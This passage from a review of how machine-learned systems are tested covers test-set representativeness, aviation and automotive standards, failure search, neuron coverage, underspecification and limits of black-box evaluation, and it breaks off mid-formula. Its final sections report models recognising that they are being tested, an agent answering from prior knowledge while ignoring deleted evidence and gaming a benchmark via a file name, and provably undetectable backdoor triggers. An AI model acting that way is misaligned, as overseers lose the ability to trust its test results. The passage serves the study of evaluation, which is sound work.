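The researchers' numerical example divides weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed into two classes each, which makes 32 categories. The test set contains 1,600 artificial driving scenarios, with extra weight on difficult conditions, such as 1.4 times the usual weight for bad weather. For strengths between 5 and 20, the total variation distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and the researchers conclude that the test set is highly representative.

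These distances are suspiciously small. Drawing 1,600 scenarios at random from the expected frequencies would typically give a distance of about 0.05, more than ten times the largest in the example. The researchers probably used the test set's own counts as their observations of real traffic. That would make the distances proportional to *s*/(*s* + 1,600), where *s* is the strength, and they almost exactly are. If so, the estimate of real traffic is nearly a copy of the test set, and any test set would appear representative. A test set with the stated weights is about 0.11 away when measured directly against the expected frequencies. The researchers warn that both sides of the comparison often come from the same limited data, and they plan to address this in later work.

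The example's interval also covers only uncertainty about the strength and leaves out sampling error. In the fog illustration, the two estimates are 18.3% and 19.5%, but 20 foggy journeys out of 100 are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 13% to 29%. If the observations came from a separate source and the interval included sampling error, the method would give engineers a range that reflects the uncertainty better than a single number does.

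### Rules and standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives detailed guidance along these lines in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper sets objectives for companies that apply for approval of a learned system, and the table lists those on completeness and representativeness. The last objective follows the wording in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

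| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State quality requirements for all training and test data, including completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets |
| DM-01 | Collect data in accordance with the operational design domain and these requirements |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate sets for training, for validation during training, and for the final test |
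| DM-07 | Verify throughout that the data meet the requirements |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test set covers the whole operational design domain with the necessary completeness and representativeness |

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes, with one dimension for each factor, and counting the data points in each box. To check representativeness, developers have to verify that they sampled independently and from the right distribution. EASA advises developers to decide what a checking technique must achieve before they choose one, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards. It sets no numerical limits. It also acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image, and that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement.

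Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, applied these objectives to neural networks that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. They had two sets of 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters, which they had produced for another purpose. One factor was the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The data covered about 90% of the bins for this factor, but in most rows the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, whereas the target distribution spread them over a range of 2,800 feet above and below. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one measure of this mismatch, was 1.04, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. The same data rated "good" on another measure, Cramér's *V*. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore pick one that the data passes, which is the danger behind EASA's advice.

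The researchers had no records of real encounters, so they based the altitude target on expert assumptions. They point out that real encounters tend to happen at small differences in altitude, so the failure may be partly due to the target. The chi-squared test, which EASA also mentions as a possible check, rejected even a factor that matched its target almost perfectly. With 1.97 million independent rows, a split of 50.1% to 49.9% would fail the test against a 50–50 target. The rows were also not independent, because many recorded successive moments of the same flight.

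For road vehicles, the specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) lists representativeness among nine desirable properties of data, along with completeness, accuracy and the independence of data sets. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, its definition requires the data to be "free of biases" and their distribution to correspond to the environment. It calls for well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leaves the boundaries between categories to more specialised standards or expert judgement.

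The EU AI Act uses the phrase "sufficiently representative", which Nessler and colleagues criticized while the law was still a draft. The phrase specifies neither a measure nor a limit, so a developer has to choose both and justify the choices. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases (EASA, 2026). In aviation, it takes effect through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it still described them as a proposal in September 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal would add them to the rules for each area of aviation.

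### Factors missing from the list

A test set can match the model of the operating conditions perfectly and still give a misleading score if the engineers have left a factor that affects the system's accuracy out of the model. Suppose the developer of the triage system matches its test set to a hospital's patients by age, sex and make of scanner, so that the distance between the two is zero on every factor it listed. In the test set, 60% of the X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drainage tube, because doctors had already treated those patients, but in the emergency department only 10% do. If the system recognises 98% of collapsed lungs with a tube and 70% of those without, it will detect 86.8% of collapsed lungs in the test and 72.8% in the emergency department.

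The number of categories in the list also affects the distance. Merging two categories never increases the total variation distance and often reduces it, and with a single category the distance is always zero. A developer can therefore make a test set look more representative by describing the operating conditions with fewer, broader categories. A reported distance means little without the list of categories used to calculate it.

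Experts are likely to leave things out when they define the operating conditions. Christensen and colleagues write that the ranges of some factors are fairly obvious, but the links between factors are almost impossible to define beforehand if they depend on something as complex as the weather. They instead derive the operational design domain from recorded data. An algorithm treats the recorded situations as anchor points and counts a new situation as inside the domain if it is close enough to them. This picks up links that no expert wrote down, but only among measured factors. By design, it does not account for how often each situation occurred. A tester could use the resulting boundary to look for gaps in a test set but would need another source for the proportions.

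Ecologists have a similar problem when they don't know how many species live in a forest. They plot the number of species found against search effort and keep looking until the curve flattens. Delseny and colleagues mention this *rarefaction curve* as a guide to how much data to collect. For a driverless train, engineers could track how often new recordings contain an object or situation that fits none of their categories. If that keeps happening, the list of categories is incomplete. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because some situations may be too rare to appear in the recordings, and the people describing the recordings may miss some differences.

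### Too many categories

Another problem is that the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of factors. Five factors with two classes each make 32 categories. Twenty factors with five classes each make 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion. Even a million test cases would leave almost all of these empty. Many of the combinations will be impossible or extremely rare, but the engineers would have to work out which ones.

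Engineers reduce the numbers by assuming that most factors do not affect each other directly. In the Warwick example, a full table for 32 categories would require 31 separate probabilities, since all 32 must add up to 1. The researchers assume that weather and speed depend only on the road type, and traffic only on the time of day, so they need just eight. The model's joint frequencies are only as accurate as those assumptions. If fog occurs mostly at night, the model will underestimate how often a car drives through fog in the dark.

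Another shortcut is to check each factor separately, as Stefani and colleagues did, but this can miss a serious mismatch. Suppose half of a clinic's X-rays come from a portable scanner, half show patients over 70, and scanner type is unrelated to age. A test set made up half of portable X-rays of patients over 70 and half of non-portable X-rays of younger patients would match the clinic on scanner type and on age. But it would contain only two of the four combinations, and its total variation distance from the clinic's X-rays would be 0.5.

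To catch such gaps, Stefani and colleagues check combinations of factors separately. EASA anticipates *pairwise coverage* for this check, meaning that every class of each factor appears at least once with every class of every other factor. Twenty factors with five classes each have 4,750 such pairs, and a single test case covers 190 of them, so fewer than a hundred well-chosen cases are enough. These cases may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. They also would not contain conditions in the right proportions, so they help check completeness but contribute nothing to an estimate of the failure rate.

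### Whether anyone can show that a test set is representative

Delseny and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They write that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a pollster can draw a random sample without knowing the distribution beforehand. The doubt is justified when the cases were not drawn at random, for example because a developer collected whatever was available or generated cases in a simulator. Only a comparison with the real conditions could then show that the proportions are right.

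For images and text, it is also unclear what to compare. Two sets of street scenes may have the same share of rain and night but differ in many details that have no name. Delseny and colleagues consider complete representativeness unlikely, perhaps theoretically impossible, for recordings of a moving scene. They are more hopeful about a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, because these all show the same part of the body and differ mainly for known reasons such as age, body size and the presence of a tumour. Chest X-rays are closer to mammograms than to street scenes, so a model of the operating conditions should work better for the triage system than for a driverless car.

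The frequencies of operating conditions are often easier to find out than correct answers. Engineers can learn how often a train runs in fog from weather records and timetables, without labelling any images or running the system. A clinic can count its portable X-rays without a diagnosis for any of them. If the developer has well-labelled cases from elsewhere, reweighting them with these counts may predict the system's accuracy at the clinic better than the original score does. Wiesbrock reports that even rough estimates of the frequencies did significantly better than combinatorial selection in his own experiments, though he tested this on a simple example. The reweighted prediction still depends on which factors the developer listed, whereas an estimate from a random sample of the clinic's own patients would not.

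The white paper reports that specialists could not agree on which data need to be representative. Some would have required it only of the test set, which provides the evidence for approval. Others objected that a developer might then discover weaknesses in the training data late and at great expense, and that the process would lose one level of verification. Since some mismatch between the data and the operating conditions will remain either way, the white paper recommends designing the larger system to cope with it, for example by adding a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data and a backup that can take over.

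## The case for searching for failures

A test set that matches the expected inputs contains few rare cases, and an average score gives each of them no more weight than an easy one. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues at Google (2021) point out that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%. They want testers of learned systems to follow engineers of ordinary software, who deliberately put a program under stress and try *corner cases*, unusual inputs or combinations of conditions that are likely to break it. Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, warns that testing only for average performance discourages developers from looking for such cases.

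An average also ignores context and severity. When a car's camera misses a stop sign, the error counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is crossing. Labelling a person as an animal counts the same as labelling a cat as a dog. Two versions of the triage system could each be right on 98% of 10,000 X-rays, even if one version's 200 errors are all false alarms and the other's include 20 missed collapsed lungs.

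Separate limits and extra sampling help only with dangers the tester already knows about, such as collapsed lungs. A search for failures may also find kinds of cases that nobody thought to list.

### Capabilities, subgroups and small variations

In ordinary software, a *unit test* checks one small piece of code against a known requirement. A tester can do something similar for a learned system by listing the capabilities it needs, collecting cases for each, and reporting the scores separately. The triage system might have to find a collapsed lung behind a collarbone, ignore a pacemaker and cope with a blurred image. A subgroup test instead splits existing cases by a recorded feature such as age or make of scanner, so it needs no new labels. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru that found commercial gender classifiers were more accurate for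 some groups of people than for others.

Small subgroups can also produce false alarms. If a system is wrong on 10% of cases in every group, and a tester looks at 20 groups of 25 cases each, there is an 87% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 20% or more. The tester should therefore retest a suspicious group on new cases.

Another method is to change an input slightly so that the answer should stay the same or change predictably. Metamorphic testing uses such changes when the right answer is unknown. In a reading comprehension experiment described by Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, adding misleading sentences to the text lowered a combined measure of precision and recall from 75% to 36%. *Fuzzing* automates the search by making many random changes. But the changes have to be realistic, or the failures they reveal may never occur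 in use. Marijan and Gotlieb report that the blurred and rescaled driving scenes generated by DeepTest were not realistic enough for testing real systems.

Developers do not seem to use all these methods widely. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test code of 11 open-source projects and found that tests for bias and fairness were rare, at 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision.

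### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on separate capabilities, using small variations of each question. The researchers, also at Google, wrote easy questions on narrow skills, such as counting objects in a picture or reversing a string of letters. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout, and each variant also had to make some model fail.

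Four people tried each original question without tools. If fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the question and its variants. After a further check for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four. The researchers published 112 and kept the other 432 private to limit leakage.

Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family. If a model is right *c* times out of six on a question, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is

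C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. One wrong answer in six reduces this chance to 5/15, or a third, and two reduce it to 1/15. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. The table shows the five models with the highest strict scores and two lower ones.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on one question | Right on all 16 tries |
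|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five average 86% on the strict score. All 18 models almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the ability but often fail to use it consistently. The table only partly supports this for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It does almost as well when it has to get the same question right four times as when it answers once, so it gets a few questions wrong nearly every time. Most of its drop to 92.4% comes from having to get four different questions right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall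 came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

The results are good evidence for testing small variations. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that produced failures. The original question was the hardest in about a quarter of failing families, as chance would predict, so testing only the originals would have missed many faults. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced failures in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11.

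The exam also revealed a pattern that human intuition might have missed. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, whereas people found the visual questions easiest and made more mistakes in logic and arithmetic. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

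But the exam does not show that the models are less reliable than people on such questions, because Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or on repeated tries. A person working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than any of the 12 best models scored on a single try. At that rate, a person whose errors were independent would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time.

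### Cases the model is least sure of

Instead of writing new questions, a tester can search a large pool of unlabelled inputs for likely failures and pay experts to label only those. Many classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and one common method, DeepGini, scores an input by

1 − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*²

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to answer *k*. If the triage system gives "urgent" a probability of 55%, the score is 0.495, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two answers. At 98% it is only 0.039. The tester has to run the model on the whole pool first, but this is usually cheap compared with a radiologist's time. Another family of methods looks for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network compared with the training data.

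*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing test cases on 17 models that classify computer code. In a task where the models had to recognise pairs of programs that do the same thing, labelling 200 cases revealed about 41 failures with random sampling and about 92 with the most successful method based on uncertainty. The gain was smaller in a task on security vulnerabilities, from about 77 failures to about 95. Such methods find real errors, but they are likely to miss those that a model makes with confidence, which may be the most dangerous if users act on that confidence.

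### Coverage inside the network

A tester can also look for parts of a network that the existing tests have not exercised. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 test images in a standard handwritten-digit dataset covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the units in three networks, so the measure seemed to reveal gaps that ordinary code coverage could not. DeepXplore then searched for inputs that raised coverage and made several networks disagree. Later measures divide each unit's usual range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count outputs beyond that range.

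Other studies also raise doubts about coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports failures on corner cases even after the tests reached 100% neuron coverage. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), Dong and colleagues found that coverage measures correlate with one another, but a network with high coverage is not necessarily robust.

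*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on language models. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One alteration was harmless, such as changing "How" to "Htow", and the other made the model give a wrong answer, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne". They added each set of copies to the originals and measured the increase in coverage. On average, the texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. Almost any new text raises coverage, so a rise is weak evidence that the tester has found a fault.

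Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by slightly altering a small part of them, and coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model on classification tasks. But a test set that produces varied activity in the network may still lack important cases. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may reach high coverage because it shares the biases of the training data. If the triage system never learned to recognise a rare disease, no unit may respond to it, and a test set without the disease could still cover the whole network.

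The choice of threshold can reverse the result. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) divided 1,000 blurred or otherwise corrupted images into 40 groups and compared each group's coverage with a network's accuracy on it. For one network, groups with higher coverage tended to contain more errors when the threshold was 0.25 (a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy) and fewer when it was 0.75 (a correlation of 0.43). A developer would have little way of knowing beforehand which threshold to use.

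*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial defence of coverage. It confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that use the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause an error. However, retraining a network on the gradient-based failures did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search had found. Coverage-guided search may therefore find some faults that gradient-based search misses, even if the coverage figure itself is a poor measure of a test set's quality.

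### From failures to a failure rate

A collection of failures does not show how often a system fails. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their exam is not a sample of everyday questions, so a score of 97.8% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong on 2.2% of what users ask. Finding failures also does not distinguish a bad system from a good one, because a tester who searches long enough will find failures in any learned system.

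Ghamizi and colleagues argue that software-testing concepts such as coverage and test oracles are "hardly applicable" to machine learning. Programmers try to fix every bug they find, whereas users of a learned system can tolerate errors within a statistical limit. A tester can also raise the number of failures at will, because each failure has many near-copies, such as the same image with one pixel changed. Of the 30 influential studies they reviewed, 16 relied on unsuitable measures such as the number of failures or neuron coverage. The researchers would judge a testing method by how much its results help to improve the model. The selection methods they tried did poorly by that standard, since ordinary extra training or standard ways of varying the training images usually improved accuracy more.

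Searching for failures also turns up mistakes in the labels. If the system and the labels are each wrong on 1% of cases, about half of the apparent failures will be label errors. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after the human trial and removed 115 of them, nearly half, after checking the questions and answers. A tester who skips this check may report many failures that are not the system's fault.

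Rostamzadeh and colleagues can reply that developers don't always need a failure rate. If a car fails to recognise pedestrians in yellow raincoats, its developer should fix the fault without waiting to learn how common such raincoats are. They recommend ranking failures by severity, which also answers the objection that some errors are tolerable.

When a developer does need an error rate, a tester can sample the difficult cases more often and reweight the results. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) argues for this when models are very accurate, because experts who label a random sample spend nearly all their time on correct answers. For example, the triage system might be unsure about 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays and wrong on 30% of those, but wrong on only 1% of the other 9,000. A random sample of 400 would contain about 16 errors, while a sample of 200 from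 each group would contain about 62. Weighting the groups by their true sizes then gives an estimate that averages 3.9%, the true error rate, and is typically off by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the random sample.

In practice, the methods that find the most failures often give poor estimates. The table shows some of Asgari and colleagues' results for detecting security vulnerabilities with 200 labelled cases.

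| How the tester chose cases | Failures found | Typical error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77 | 3.4 points |
| Adaptive search for failures (DeepEST) | 95 | 8.4 points |
| More often if uncertain, without repeats (RHC) | 94 | 14.6 points |
| More often if uncertain, with repeats (SUPS) | 82 | 3.1 points |
| From groups spread over all levels of uncertainty (KCenterHT) | 76 | 2.8 points |

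*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced DeepEST to both find failures and estimate accuracy, but here it did only the first well. The weights in such methods can become very large. If the system gets an X-ray wrong that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, that X-ray counts as 1,000 errors, or 10% of a pool of 10,000. In the task on matching programs, one method that weighted cases this way had a typical error of 35 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the size of the pool reduced the typical error to about 6 points.

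A tester can reweight cases to estimate the error rate in everyday use only if the cases came from a known pool with known chances of selection. Kelly and colleagues wrote their own questions, so reweighting the exam's scores can't produce that estimate.

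## The case that input-output tests cannot be enough

Random samples, matched test sets and searches for failures all evaluate a system by its outputs on chosen inputs. If every collapsed lung in a test set also shows a drainage tube, a triage system that relies on the edge of the lung can get exactly the same results as one that relies on the tube, although the second would be dangerous in an emergency department. Nobody disputes that such pairs of systems are possible, but some researchers make the stronger claim that ordinary training often produces them, and that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may have no way to tell them apart.

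### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure selects for a good one.

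In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault would score just as well as one with it. This differs from a case where a shortcut improves the score. In one earlier study, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped to predict the labels, so any model trained for the best score would have learned to use it.

A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. A β of 0.6 with a *D* of 2.5 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 6% of the population is infectious in the first and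 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the predicted peak depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting started.

They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier and changed only the *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. On the standard test, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's standard score did little to predict its score on damaged images. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies typically gave different answers for half of the images, compared with a quarter of the standard images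 of the same kinds of object.

The medical results were less clear-cut. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for the smaller number of these photographs (287, against 3,712 in the standard test). Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also varied in accuracy between skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most skin types, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

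In each experiment, the researchers found the differences by running the models on more inputs, in trials they call *stress tests* and recommend. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a single held-out score, but not against input-output testing in general. A clinic can still measure the failure rate of whichever version it is about to install by testing that version on a random sample of its own patients.

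### Retraining and individual cases

A test of one version is weaker evidence about the next one, even if the developer changes only the random seed. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured this in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a language model that transcribes speech six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words the versions got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst.

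The usual confidence interval leaves out this variation because it accounts only for the choice of test cases. For Black speakers in a third collection, the interval for one version was 1.76 points wide, while the error rates of the six versions spanned 4.68 points. The researchers also compared the seed's effect with that of a deliberate design choice, how strongly the system compresses sound. The seed mattered more in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training data, but in only 6 with 960 hours of more varied data. They studied one family of models, in English only.

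In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another must account for this variation, but a hospital choosing between two finished products can ignore it, since the hospital will use exactly the versions it tests.

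Equally accurate versions can also treat individuals differently. If two versions of the triage system are each wrong on 4% of X-rays, they may disagree on up to 8%. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who has some reason to question a rejection because an equally accurate model would approve the application. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which models of similar accuracy do not all agree. Ambiguity reached about 50% on one dataset but was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

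Developers can estimate this disagreement without training thousands of models. In one experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied set of models gave nearly the same ambiguity as a set of about two million. A hospital could run a few extra versions of its triage system and have a radiologist look first at the X-rays on which the versions disagree. This check would not catch an error that all the versions make.

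### A condition that is rare in testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits that apply however cleverly a tester analyses the results. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. Four numbers describe the situation:

- ε is the rate of the condition in testing. Here, one test trip in 10,000 is in snow.
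- δ is its rate in use. The buyer drives in snow on 30% of trips.
- *L* is the *loss gap*, the difference between the average loss in snow and in other conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car fails on every snowy trip and on no others, *L* is 1.
- *m* is the number of test trips, here 500.

The tester has to estimate how often the car will fail for this buyer. It could be a safe car, which never fails, or an unsafe one, which fails only in snow. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two cars the expected error of the estimate is at least

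(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

The last factor, the chance that none of the 500 trips is in snow, is 95.1%, so the bound is 0.075 × 0.951, or 7.1%. No estimation method can guarantee an expected error below about 7 percentage points.

Without a snowy trip, the two cars produce identical results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates are 0% and 30%, so the errors in the two estimates add up to at least 30 points. The larger expected error is therefore at least 15 × 0.951, or 14.3 points, which is twice Srivastava's limit. A tester who answers "15%" after seeing no snow achieves exactly 14.3 points.

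By the arithmetic of the zero-failure bound, the tester would need about 30,000 trips of the same kind for a 95% chance of at least one in snow. Driving in snow on purpose would take far less effort. The theorem's bound applies only to a tester who draws trips blindly from the wrong mix of conditions. If the tester samples the buyer's own trips, ε is 0.3 and the bound is practically zero. The theorem is therefore a good argument for the sampling that Nessler and colleagues demand, or for Wiesbrock's models of operating conditions, but a weaker argument against testing itself.

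A tester can deliberately test in snow only if someone thinks of snow. Srivastava also considers a failure condition scattered at random over all possible inputs, where choosing each input based on earlier results works no better than guessing. The bound is then (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is only 0.0024 percentage points with the same numbers. It is so small because users don't know where the bad inputs are either, so they encounter them as rarely as the tester does. Such a condition can be rare in every test but common in use only if someone knows how to trigger it. Under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava shows that a model could contain unsafe behaviour that someone with secret information can trigger at will, but that no tester with realistic computing power could detect from inputs and outputs alone.

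These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. They matter most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier. If a hospital trusts its supplier, an overlooked portable scanner is a greater risk than a secret trigger.

### Whether an answer came from the evidence

A correct output may not come from the data it is supposed to be based on. AI agents now analyse scientific data from start to finish, and benchmarks grade their final answers. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, from a dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

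Zhang and Li prove that nobody can tell from one run whether the answer depended on the evidence, even with a full record of the agent's steps. For any record and answer, one can imagine a second agent that behaves identically on these data but would respond differently if the data changed. Any grader who sees only the original run must give both agents the same mark.

Their remedy is to run the agent again on altered data. For each question, they made one version of the data with irrelevant changes, such as shuffled cells, one without the evidence for the answer, and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They checked every version with a statistic chosen in advance. They also had to clean the files, because one agent had worked out an alteration from a file name left inside a compressed file.

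A correct answer counted towards *evidence-grounded accuracy* only if the agent also passed two checks. When the evidence was missing, the agent had to change its answer or report that the data were insufficient. When the evidence was reversed, the agent's answer had to follow the reversed evidence. The table gives the results for five models on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
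|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The least accurate model, Haiku 4.5, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer without saying why when the evidence was missing. With only 18 questions, the order of the models is uncertain, but the gap between accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy is large for every model.

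An agent that sticks to established biology when the data contradict it is not necessarily wrong, since a good scientist might also suspect the data. However, in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. In another experiment, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the ten questions about genes with meaningless codes. The Claude models then followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The models could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have interfered.

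The remedy is itself an input-output test, so the proof rules out only judging from a single run, not judging from outputs in general. A tester could do the same with the triage system by painting out the drainage tube in an X-ray of a collapsed lung. If the answer changes from "urgent" to "routine", the system was relying on the tube. Such reruns can't settle the matter completely, because two systems may respond alike to every alteration the tester tries but differently to one the tester hasn't tried.

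### Models that recognise tests

A further difficulty is that some language models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made remarks to this effect in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but took the remarks as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

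More recent models also show signs of recognising tests. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model before release, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report, also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

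In Srivastava's terms, a model that always recognised tests and behaved differently in use would have an ε of 0 and a δ of 1, and no number of ordinary tests would reveal this. Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested, and in practice the tester does not know which 100 they are. With 100 tests instead of 1,000, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

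A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. To find out whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, a tester has to compare how it behaves with and without that recognition, either by making the tests harder to distinguish from real use or by interfering with the model's internal activity.

### Inspecting the inside of a model

Anthropic has tried the second approach. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looks in the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test without saying so, then suppresses those signs to study the effect. No test of outputs alone could do this. The method is part of *interpretability*, the study of what the activity inside a network represents.

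A common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and reports whether some condition is present. Srivastava gives a number of cases that is enough to estimate a model's risk with a probe, and presents it as a way around the limits on ordinary testing. If a probe detects the condition with probability α<sub>1</sub> when it is present, and correctly reports its absence with probability α<sub>0</sub>, its quality is γ = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> − 1. To estimate the risk to within *r*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

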